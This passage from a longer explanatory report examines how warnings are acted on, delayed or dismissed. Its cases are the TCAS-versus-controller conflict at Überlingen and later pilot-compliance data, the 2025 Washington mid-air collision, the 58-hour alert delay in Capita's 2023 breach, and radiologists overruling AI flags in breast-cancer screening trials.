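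The Zurich controller's instruction came about a minute after that moment but could still have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. But the controller did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend, because nobody had yet activated the data link that could have sent TCAS orders to the ground. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and showed the Boeing's descent only eight seconds before the collision.

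TCAS can reverse its orders if a pilot goes the wrong way, but the version on both aircraft did this only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. This condition was meant to stop the orders from switching back and forth. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same altitude, so neither crew received a reversal.

### Why obeying the controller was defensible

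The BFU lists the Tupolev crew's descent as one of the immediate causes of the accident. But the crew's guidance on which order to follow was contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a visual lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Its table of responses presented a TCAS order to climb as a "recommendation to the crew", but the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's clearance.

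The Tupolev crew had the authority to act on either the controller's order or the TCAS order, but no clear rule about which took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Its clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. European regulators did advise pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but their guidance had no legal force for either airline.

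They also had little practice with TCAS. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and the airline had no simulator equipped with it. The crew had studied the system and passed a test, but neither pilot had responded to a real resolution advisory. Even the Boeing pilots, who had practised in a simulator, had not trained for conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller.

The timing also made the crew more likely to follow the controller. His instruction came first, and the pilot was already pushing the nose down when the TCAS command sounded. The instruction also matched what the crew expected, since they had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute. The controller then repeated his instruction and wrongly said that the other aircraft was to the right, which sent the instructor looking on the wrong side. The crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night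 they could not judge its height.

The best argument against the crew's decision to descend is that TCAS coordinates its orders. If the other aircraft had the same system, an order to climb meant that the other crew was probably receiving an order to descend. The controller could see more of the airspace, but he could not give both crews complementary orders at the same instant. A crew who understood this would have had a strong reason to climb. The manual also banned manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, and the copilot raised the conflict while more than 30 seconds remained. Obeying the controller's first instruction was reasonable, but continuing to descend after the copilot objected was a mistake, although the rules and training had made it likely.

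Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in the same way 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend instead of a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the crews saw each other in time for the 747 to dive beneath the DC-10. The sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The incident had already shown that trained pilots might follow a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and that an aircraft obeying TCAS would then move in the same direction as theirs. But Japan's investigators did not publish their final report until July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision.

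### The priority rule and what pilots do

In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The BFU had argued that TCAS could work only if every crew complied, because a pilot has no better basis for a decision in the time available. ICAO had already told controllers not to interfere once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, but at Überlingen that report came 13 seconds before the collision and the controller missed it. The new rule protects the crew even if the controller does not know about the advisory.

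Pilots still often fail to follow resolution advisories. Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment*, describes how analysts at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measured pilots' responses using radar recordings covering 365 days and nine million flight hours in core European airspace. They confirmed each advisory from a message the aircraft had sent to the ground. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, classify 38% of the advisories as followed and 58% as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

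Those figures include many advisories that tell a pilot to change an existing rate of climb or descent, so they don't show that a third of pilots dive when ordered to climb. For plain "climb" and "descend" orders, FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions reached 22% and that correct responses never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots went the right way or stayed level but did not reach the required vertical speed. Some responses were merely slow. Drozdowski and Michalski found that compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the order, although pilots were still responding incorrectly to almost a third of orders.

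*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that recordings from the aircraft could overcome the limits of the radar method, but that commercial and legal obstacles make such data hard to obtain. An earlier EUROCONTROL study, reported in Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots in a sample of more than 800 flights failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The studies may have judged responses differently, so the difference between 25% and 58% is not good evidence that pilots got worse, but both found far more non-compliance than the priority rule allows.

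It is harder to establish whether this makes flying much more dangerous. Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* gives an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and says that better compliance would reduce the risk further. In 2015, EUROCONTROL analysed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close en route. Seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those a pilot had not followed a resolution advisory and only luck prevented a collision. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that pilots also fail to follow advisories in dangerous encounters.

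Most resolution advisories do not precede a collision, which probably helps explain why pilots disobey them. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report on a later accident, describes how an aircraft climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another can trigger an advisory even though its pilot is about to level off. The pilots may know about the planned level-off, but TCAS has only the current speeds and altitudes. Pilots who think an advisory is needless are often right, just as column separation was often the correct explanation for alarms at Enbridge. But following a needless advisory usually means only changing altitude by a few hundred feet and making a radio call, so compliance is worthwhile even if the chance of a collision is tiny.

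Training explains part of the problem. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practised orders to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. But among pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory, only about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so requiring a course is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Another repair is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. According to 50SkyShades, Airbus added this function to its A380 and A350 jets partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The function removes the step at which the Tupolev's crew rejected the order, as long as pilots leave the autopilot in control. Pritchett and Fleming tested several remedies in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013). Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, a figure that is not specific to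 any one remedy. Training helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic manoeuvres increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for climbs through the other aircraft's altitude, so automation needs testing on rarer orders as well as common ones.

Neither a priority rule nor an autopilot helps if TCAS is off. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports an average of 122 flights a day in core European airspace with the system out of service. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found aircraft flying with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. TCAS switches to that mode automatically close to the ground.

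### The Washington collision of 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was on its final approach to runway 33, and the helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that passed close to the approach path.

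The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory, a warning to look for nearby aircraft, about 20 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft was 448 feet above the ground. It did not order the pilots to climb because TCAS blocks all such orders, called resolution advisories, below about 900 feet during a descent. Designers set this limit because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off had been triggering nuisance advisories in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but regulators and manufacturers never lowered the limit. The NTSB found that the pilots saw the helicopter, which was hard to pick out against the city lights, only about one second before impact.

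The helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance system. Its crew carried tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes. Their helmets could not receive the app's audio, and the cabin was too noisy for them to hear it otherwise.

In the control tower, a conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. A tone sounded, "CA" flashed beside both aircraft on the radar display, and their names appeared in a list of conflicts. Three algorithms can trigger this alert, some by predicting the aircraft's paths and others from their current positions. The display looks the same whichever one triggers it, and the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

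Controllers at the airport heard these alerts often. The tone was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident, though some of these captured the same alert. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances. It also cites research on 607 alerts, which found that controllers did not respond to 44% of those around airports. When they did act, they had usually started before the alert sounded. This resembles the earlier finding that controllers facing many false alerts still handled true ones well because they were already watching the traffic. Watching the traffic offers less protection when a controller has too much else to watch.

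The controller on duty was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he was managing 12 aircraft in the 90 seconds before the collision. He told investigators that he had said to his supervisor about ten minutes before the collision that he felt "a little overwhelmed", but the supervisor did not reduce his workload.

The controller responded to the alert. Six seconds after it began, once he had finished with another helicopter, he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked most of the instruction. The instructor pilot replied that he had an aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller approved the request 15 seconds before the collision.

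The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet when he first reported it in sight, about two minutes before the collision. It was then one of several lights in a tight cluster near the horizon. His later answer reassured the controller more than it should have. The controller had checked the machine's alert with the instructor, which is often a sensible approach, but the instructor was relying on a mistaken identification and had missed the crucial instruction.

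Federal procedures called for the controller to issue a safety alert, telling each crew where the other aircraft was and, if feasible, instructing them to turn, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB found that such an alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. The controller had accepted that the aircraft were too close and had the authority to separate them, but he had little time and a heavy workload, and asking a question took less thought than composing two sets of instructions. The alert he had received was therefore stranded, even though he responded to it within seconds.

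The NTSB recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the danger. It also wants the FAA to require a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, and to study whether the system could safely issue orders at lower altitudes. In simulations of the accident, ACAS X with a lower altitude cutoff gave the jet's crew an order to manoeuvre and reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. Without the lower cutoff, the crew would only have received a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. FAA studies found that the aeroplane version of ACAS X reduces the overall alert rate by 65%, which could make orders near the ground more practical. No airline was using the system when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

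## The Capita data breach of 2023: a security alert left for 58 hours

The controller in Washington began responding to his alert within six seconds, but staff at Capita, a British outsourcing company, took 58 hours to disconnect an infected laptop from the network after a high-priority security alert. By then an intruder controlled an administrator's account. The following week the intruder copied the personal data of 6,656,037 people, including pension records, passport scans and health information. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) traces what happened to the alert almost hour by hour.

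### How a security operations centre works

Analysts in a security operations centre rely on software installed on laptops and servers to detect hostile programs and unusual behaviour. A central system collects the alerts and gives each one a priority, which at Capita ranged from P1 (the most urgent) to P4. In a step called triage, an analyst then judges whether the alert is real and how serious it is, following a written procedure called a runbook. If an intruder seems to be on the machine, somebody has to isolate it by disconnecting it from the rest of the network.

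Isolation works best early. An ordinary employee's account gives an intruder little access, so the intruder looks for one with wider rights. Once the intruder has one, isolating the first machine is no longer enough. The ICO cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders take one hour and 58 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. That was a normal target, since 16 other providers promised response times of 15 minutes to four hours, averaging just over one hour.

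### What happened after the alert

| Time in March 2023 | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22nd, 07:52 | 8 minutes before | A malicious file reaches an employee's laptop |
| 22nd, 08:00 | 0 | Detection software raises a P2 alert |
| 22nd, about 08:50 | 50 minutes | An automatic message warns the centre of a missed response target |
| 22nd, 12:21 | 4 hours 21 minutes | The intruder logs on with an administrator's account |
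| 23rd, 13:06 | 29 hours | Software detects the theft of passwords from the laptop |
| 24th, 18:07 | 58 hours | The centre isolates the laptop |
| 29th, 09:22 | 7 days | Capita declares a major incident |
| 29th, 17:26 | 7 days 9 hours | The intruder begins copying data out |
| 31st, 00:22 | 8 days 16 hours | The intruder begins locking Capita's systems with ransomware |

The alert was easy to understand. It was in plain English, with phrases such as "Threat Alert – High" and "Privilege Escalation", and it identified the machine and the runbook to follow.

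The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to a single device. The one-hour claim is well supported, because the intruder first used the administrator's account more than three hours after that deadline. The four-hour claim is weaker, because that deadline fell only 21 minutes before the first use, and the intruder must have gained control of the account some time before using it.

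Capita also had almost five days between isolating the laptop and losing the data. Under the runbook, analysts had to find out how far an attack had spread, but the regulator could not establish whether anyone had done so. On 28 March staff took three devices offline because of suspicious activity. The same day, a scan of the original laptop found nothing, and they reconnected it.

The delay did so much damage partly because Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, which stops someone who controls one part of a network from taking over the rest. Security testers working for Capita had reported this weakness by August 2022. Fixing it would have given the slow security team more time to respond.

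### Which step failed

Late responses were normal at Capita. The centre's target was to answer P2 alerts within an hour, and it did so for 26% of them in November 2022, 23% in December, 19% in January, 29% in February and 25% in March. Capita never met its target for any priority level in the six months before the attack or the six months after it. The monthly percentages don't show how late the other responses were, so they don't show how unusual a 58-hour wait was.

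Capita told the regulator that the centre had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. In the first three weeks of March, the daily number of alerts was 22% above its recent average, and the number of P2 alerts was double. But the centre had performed worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts. No P1 alert was open on the morning of the attack, so the analyst had nothing more urgent to deal with.

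A lack of staff is a better explanation. Capita often had only one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. The ICO cites studies suggesting that a centre with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift. At that rate, a lone analyst would have about seven minutes to investigate each alert, while each analyst in a team of three would have about 22. When alerts arrive faster than analysts can clear them, the queue grows, and an alert can wait for days without anyone deciding to ignore it.

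There is little evidence that Capita's staff disbelieved the alert. Capita said it had not linked the suspicious file to a known hostile program when the software detected it, so the company may have underestimated the danger. But the regulator did not report that any analyst had called the alert false, as Enbridge's analyst did on the conference call.

Capita's 2025 explanation points to a different failure. Capita said that its software had stopped the suspicious process immediately, but that the centre's staff had no means of disconnecting the laptop straight away, so they had raised a ticket asking for someone to do it. If that is right, the alert was stranded, because the centre took it seriously but had to wait for somebody else to act. The ICO pointed out that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned the automatic stop, and described the accounts as contradictory. It also found that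 the stop had come too late, because the file had already put two more malicious programs on the laptop. The maker of Capita's detection software advertised that it could isolate a device with a single click, so the ICO thought that Capita could have contained the threat with the tools it already had, if it had configured them properly.

The best-supported explanation for the delay is a queue caused by too few staff, possibly made worse by the lack of a quick way to isolate a machine. The notice does not suggest that a manager refused permission to isolate the laptop. It also does not make clear whether anyone opened the alert on the first day, or who was supposed to deal with the ticket. If nobody opened it, the alert was neither rejected nor stranded, because nobody had judged it. More analysts would shorten the queue of unopened alerts, but an alert that an analyst believed could still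 wait for someone with the means to isolate the machine.

The regulator also argued that Capita's software should have raised the alert to P1 once it detected the two additional programs, which often precede ransomware. But Capita was missing its P1 target too, so a higher priority would not have guaranteed a quick response.

Senior managers knew the centre was performing badly. Staff made a case for more money in September 2022, and Capita approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack. Even so, the centre often had only one analyst per shift until November 2023.

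### What the regulator accepted in mitigation

The ICO first proposed fines totalling £45 million for Capita and its pensions subsidiary. Capita admitted that its security had been inadequate but called the amount disproportionate. It also argued that the one-hour target was a deliberately ambitious internal goal and that the ICO should not judge the company against it. The ICO replied that it had to assess how Capita's security measures worked in practice.

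The ICO reduced the calculated fines by 20% because Capita had offered a year of credit monitoring to the people affected, set up a call centre, paid specialists to look for the stolen data online, worked with other authorities and admitted liability. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a public summary, also lists Capita's security improvements after the attack as a mitigating factor. The penalty notice treats them as neutral, because any company should make such improvements.

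Other factors reduced the fines much more. The regulator cut them by a further 65%, mainly because it was fining two companies in one group for the same failures and because of Capita's finances. A settlement then brought the total down from £20.3 million to £14 million, or about £2.10 for each person affected. The regulator found no evidence that those people had suffered significant harm, although it judged the potential for harm to be high.

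### Target and Ireland's health service

In 2013, the American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and outside analyses, describes urgent alerts on 30 November and again around 2 December, as intruders installed software to move the stolen data out. Antivirus software had already flagged the same server. The data began leaving on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first urgent alert to prevent the loss. It learned of the breach ten days later from the US Department of Justice. The alert carried only the generic label "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false positive. According to Advisen's *Target missed chances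 to prevent massive data breach* (2014), Target's finance chief told the committee that the company was re-examining "the judgments that were made at that time". His wording suggests someone assessed the alerts and decided not to act, which would make this a rejection, but the public evidence is not enough to confirm it.

In Ireland, intruders spent eight weeks inside the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, before launching ransomware on 14 May 2021. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), PwC's review for the HSE's board, describes several earlier detections that the HSE failed to treat as a security incident. On 10 May one hospital asked its security supplier about some alerts, and the supplier said the risk was low because antivirus software had dealt with the threat. On 12 May a second hospital, Beaumont (named in the Comptroller and Auditor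 General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, 2022), warned the HSE about malicious activity. HSE staff investigated and concluded that the activity had started at the hospital, but it was coming from the HSE's own servers. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed about unhandled threats. The ransomware struck at about one o'clock the next morning. The HSE had only about 15 security staff for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC judged that they lacked the expertise for the job. Staff shortages and a mistaken explanation both contributed to this failure, whereas at Capita the evidence points mainly to staff shortages.

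### Automatic isolation and AI triage

Security software can respond to a flag without waiting for an analyst, by stopping a process, deleting a file or isolating the whole machine. Capita said its software stopped a process. Target's software could have deleted files, but its security team had not allowed it to. Isolation is the most thorough response because it also blocks hostile programs that the software has not recognised. Analysts can usually reach an isolated machine through a protected connection, so they can inspect it and reconnect it if the flag was wrong.

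A false alarm then interrupts whatever work depends on that machine. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that most customers of Target's supplier had turned off automatic deletion. The software was known for flagging harmless data, and deleting that data could halt a business's email and web traffic.

The confidence required before software acts automatically should depend on the cost of a needless action and the loss that a timely one prevents. Suppose that isolating a laptop needlessly wastes £200 of work, and that one real intrusion in a thousand would grow into a £14 million loss if nobody isolated the machine. Leaving a real intrusion alone then has an expected loss of £14,000, so isolation is worthwhile if the flag has more than about a 1.4% chance of being true. If isolating an important server needlessly would cost £200,000,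 the threshold rises to about 93%. These figures are invented, but they show why an organisation might isolate laptops automatically and leave critical servers to a person. That person must be on duty and have the authority to disconnect the servers, or the alert will be stranded.

The HSE eventually had to switch off all its systems and disconnect the national health network from the internet. Staff worked with pen and paper, without access to patient records or laboratory systems. Recovery took more than four months. Isolating a few machines in early May would have been far less disruptive, even if it had proved unnecessary.

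The evidence that automatic responses help is encouraging but indirect. Ireland's Department of Health faced the same attack as the HSE. When its security supplier warned it on 13 May, it called in specialists, who installed detection and response software on most of its systems. PwC found that these actions blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of the department's machines. But people at the department also believed the warning and acted on it that day, so the result cannot be attributed to the software alone. The ICO concluded that prompt isolation would have contained the Capita attack, but that is a judgement about what would have happened, and it applies equally to isolation by a person.

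AI triage, in which software investigates alerts and closes those it considers harmless, reduces the number that people must review. If it correctly closed 70% of 200 daily alerts, a lone analyst would have 24 minutes for each of the rest instead of seven. The new risk is that the software could close a true alert, which nobody would then see unless staff checked a sample of closed alerts. None of the official investigations of these three breaches measured whether AI triage shortens response times. Suppliers' claims are a poor substitute for such measurements. Capita took 58 hours to respond, although the maker of its software promised that the product would "enable immediate action".

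In the autumn of 2026, attackers' use of AI sped up attacks, which made delay more harmful. If an intruder needs only 30 minutes to do what took more than four hours at Capita, analysts who take an hour to respond to each alert will be too late. More frequent attacks also lengthen the queue of alerts if the number of staff stays the same. But they make each alert more likely to be true, which strengthens the case for isolating a laptop before investigating.

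## Breast screening: when radiologists dismiss cancers that AI flagged

At Capita, an alert could wait for days because there were too few people to read it. In breast screening, radiologists examine the images that software flags, usually with the suspicious area marked, and still dismiss most of the flags. Nearly all of those dismissals are correct, but a few of the women they send home have cancer, and nobody can tell which ones until symptoms appear or the next screening finds the cancer.

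### Double reading and the consensus discussion

Screening programmes offer women without symptoms a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. In double reading, two radiologists examine each woman's images independently. In Germany, if either reader finds the images suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). British centres have a similar step called arbitration. Some arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others review every proposed recall.

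The conference filters out false alarms. Of every 1,000 women in the German data, about 118 had images that went to a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

AI software can sort the mammograms before anyone reads them, replace one of the two readers, or act as a third. It can also warn a radiologist who has just marked an image normal, or reopen a case that both readers have cleared. A flag that comes after the reading is harder to accept because the radiologist has to reverse a decision.

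### Who raised the flag in ScreenTrustCAD

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the result from a third reader, Lunit's AI software. Every examination that any of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such studies, reports that one radiologist and the AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

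In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later grouped the results for 54,991 women by the source of the flag. Their positive predictive value is the share of recalled women, rather than of all flagged women, who had cancer.

| Who flagged the images | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
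| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

The consensus groups were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet cancer was more than six times as common among the women they recalled after an AI flag. Altogether, they recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged and found cancer in 18 of them.

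In effect, the groups wanted more evidence before acting on the AI's flag than on a colleague's. If they had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only cases too, they would have recalled 182 more women. Even if none of those women had cancer, the predictive value for AI-only recalls would have been 7.1%, still twice the figure for one radiologist's flag.

However, this calculation doesn't show that the groups missed any cancers. The 22% is an average for the 86 women they picked out, presumably because they could see something suspicious when they looked again. The other 1,800 may have been at much lower risk, and without further tests nobody knew how many had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the low recall rate might reflect fainter signs in the images rather than mistrust. The researchers still had to count the interval cancers,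 those diagnosed between one screening and the next.

Two other studies help show what might have been found under a more generous policy. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used a similar design at a German screening unit. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) showed AI flags to radiologists in Aberdeen only after routine double reading had ended in a decision not to recall.

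| Study | AI-only flags | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 12 |

The German unit recalled almost four times the share of these women that the Swedish groups did, but found about as many cancers per flag. The comparison is rough because each study found few cancers and the studies used different software. Still, it suggests that recalling more of the Swedish women would have found few extra cancers straight away.

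*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides better evidence that radiologists respond differently to an AI's opinion than to a colleague's. It compared second readings that followed a radiologist's first reading with those that followed an AI's. The AI and the radiologists caught nearly the same share of cancers on the first reading (83.6% and 84.3%). After the second reading, the share was 90.7% if a radiologist had gone first but 85.2% if the AI had. The second readers had some reason to discount the AI, since it correctly cleared 71.5% of healthy women, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

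### The German safety net

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer first showed the images without marks. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning.

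| Step in the AI-supported group | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations in the group | 260,739 | |
| Score high enough for a warning | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Warning shown to a radiologist | 2,233 | 56% |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

No warning appeared in the other 1,726 high-scoring cases, because no radiologist using the AI viewer had marked the images normal. Radiologists therefore accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, or about half. Dividing 1,077 by all 3,959 high-scoring cases gives only 27%, because that total includes cases with no warning to accept. Half of the accepted warnings did not lead to a recall. In all, 1,692 of the 2,233 warnings did not lead to a recall.

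PRAIM's warnings led to recalls far more often than ScreenTrustCAD's AI-only flags, probably because PRAIM's software was more selective. Its threshold was set to trigger warnings for about 1.5% of examinations, whereas ScreenTrustCAD's AI flagged 5.5%. The groups also differed, because a PRAIM warning required only one reader to have marked the images normal. Radiologists appear to have taken the warnings seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on examinations with warnings, compared with 30 seconds on those the software had not classified.

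After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.7 in the control group, with no increase in recalls. The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000, so they could account for most of the difference. But PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read images the software had tagged as normal, then switched for the rest to their usual viewer, which had better tools for suspicious images and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this habit as well as they could.

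Switching viewers also meant that no one saw some of the flags. In the control group, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for a warning that the radiologists reading them could not see, so any dismissals they made were not rejections of the AI.

Eisemann and colleagues did not know whether the radiologists who rejected warnings had avoided needless recalls or missed cancers. They left that question to a follow-up after two to three years, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

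A test on past mammograms gives a rough idea of what the follow-up might find. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the top 1% of safety-net scores included 3,795 cancers found at screening and 147 interval cancers. The top 2% included 4,548 and 265. Among women with such high scores whose cancer was not found at screening or who had none, about 2% developed an interval cancer. At that rate, 30 to 40 of the 1,692 German women whose warnings led to no recall would develop one. The true number could well be lower, because radiologists had already looked again and picked out the most suspicious cases.

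### What became of the dismissed flags

The most direct evidence comes from two London screening centres. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up, to compare the original two readers with a workflow in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Working in pairs, 22 readers carried out new arbitrations for both workflows. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

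Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings and 34% of those found at the next round, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to about 9% and 8% in the AI workflow and 6% and 5.5% in the human workflow. The arbitrating pairs had removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

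This matters for forecasts of what AI will add to screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's system on a larger set of mammograms. It simulated replacing the second reader and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7%. But Warren and colleagues had people make the arbitration decisions and found no significant difference in detection.

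The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next round, and that round found the other 52. But the pairs also overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, so about 96% of the dismissals were correct. If they had recalled all 2,400 women, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%.

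The AI also marked the wrong place in many of the 93 women. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of them. In 24 the AI had marked only the correct place, in 20 it had marked other places as well, and in four women with more than one cancer it had found one of the cancers. In the remaining 36 it had marked the wrong place. These 36 women did have cancer, but a reader who examined the marked area and found nothing there had a sound reason to reject the flag, and recalling the women might not have led anyone to the cancer.

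### Reasons to dismiss a flag

At the rate in the London study, 25 women would have had further tests for every one who had a cancer or later developed one. Those tests cause anxiety and sometimes lead to a biopsy. Under the action rule, recalling all the women is worthwhile only if the benefit of an early diagnosis outweighs the harm of about 25 needless recalls. Many people would accept that many recalls if the tests were sure to find a dangerous cancer, but some of these cancers may have been too small to confirm at the time.

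Google's system showed boxes around suspicious areas without a score, so a barely suspicious area was marked the same way as a highly suspicious one, and the readers had no way to recall only the most likely cases. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's confidence, and perhaps recalling women with very high scores without arbitration.

Radiologists can also use evidence that some AI systems lack. In Aberdeen, they dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flags, 54% of these because the area had not noticeably changed since an earlier mammogram and another 30% because it had benign features. Google's AI did not examine earlier mammograms, but the PRAIM software used them where they existed, which may be another reason radiologists accepted its warnings more often.

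A lack of change between mammograms can falsely reassure readers. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women in London whose cancers the readers dismissed, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI workflow. Readers who saw no change since the last mammogram may have wrongly ruled out a slow-growing cancer, much as Enbridge's analysts wrongly ruled out a leak.

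AI may also increase overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, screening found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, in 1.4 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 0.8 per 1,000 in the control group. The rates of invasive cancer were closer, at 5.2 and 4.8 per 1,000, and the difference could be due to chance. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Treating such cancers early may do some women more harm than good.

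Overdiagnosis does not justify every dismissal, though. Of the 204 cancers found after PRAIM's warnings, 142 were invasive. One of the Swedish cancers flagged only by the AI had already spread to a lymph node. A radiologist usually cannot tell whether a faint mark on a mammogram is a dangerous cancer, so the clinic does further tests.

### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

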